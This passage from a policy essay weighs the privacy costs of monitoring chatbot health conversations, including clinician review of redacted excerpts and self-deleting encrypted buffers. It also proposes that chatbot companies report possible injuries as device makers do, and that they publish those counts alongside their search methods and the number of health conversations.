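The privacy objection is harder to answer, because monitoring means that people or software read conversations about pregnancy, drinking and suicide. Liu and Liu warn that extending their scheme to general assistants could require scanning everyone's messages to find the ones about health. One answer is to have software do the routine reading and show clinicians redacted excerpts. When someone reports an injury, the product can ask permission to open that one conversation. For users who decline storage, Liu and Liu suggest a small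 encrypted buffer that deletes itself unless someone reports a possible adverse event. If a user collapses three weeks after getting advice, a two-week buffer will already have deleted the conversation that investigators need.

Chatbot companies could report injuries their product may have contributed to, as device makers already do. This would address the objection some companies may raise that they can't report injuries whose cause they can't establish. A fairer objection is that published counts can make the companies that search hardest for injuries look worse. A company with 50 reported injuries may have a dangerous product, or it may be the only one that asks its users what happened. Companies therefore need to publish these counts with the number of health conversations, the share of users who answered follow-up questions, and a description of how they searched for injuries.
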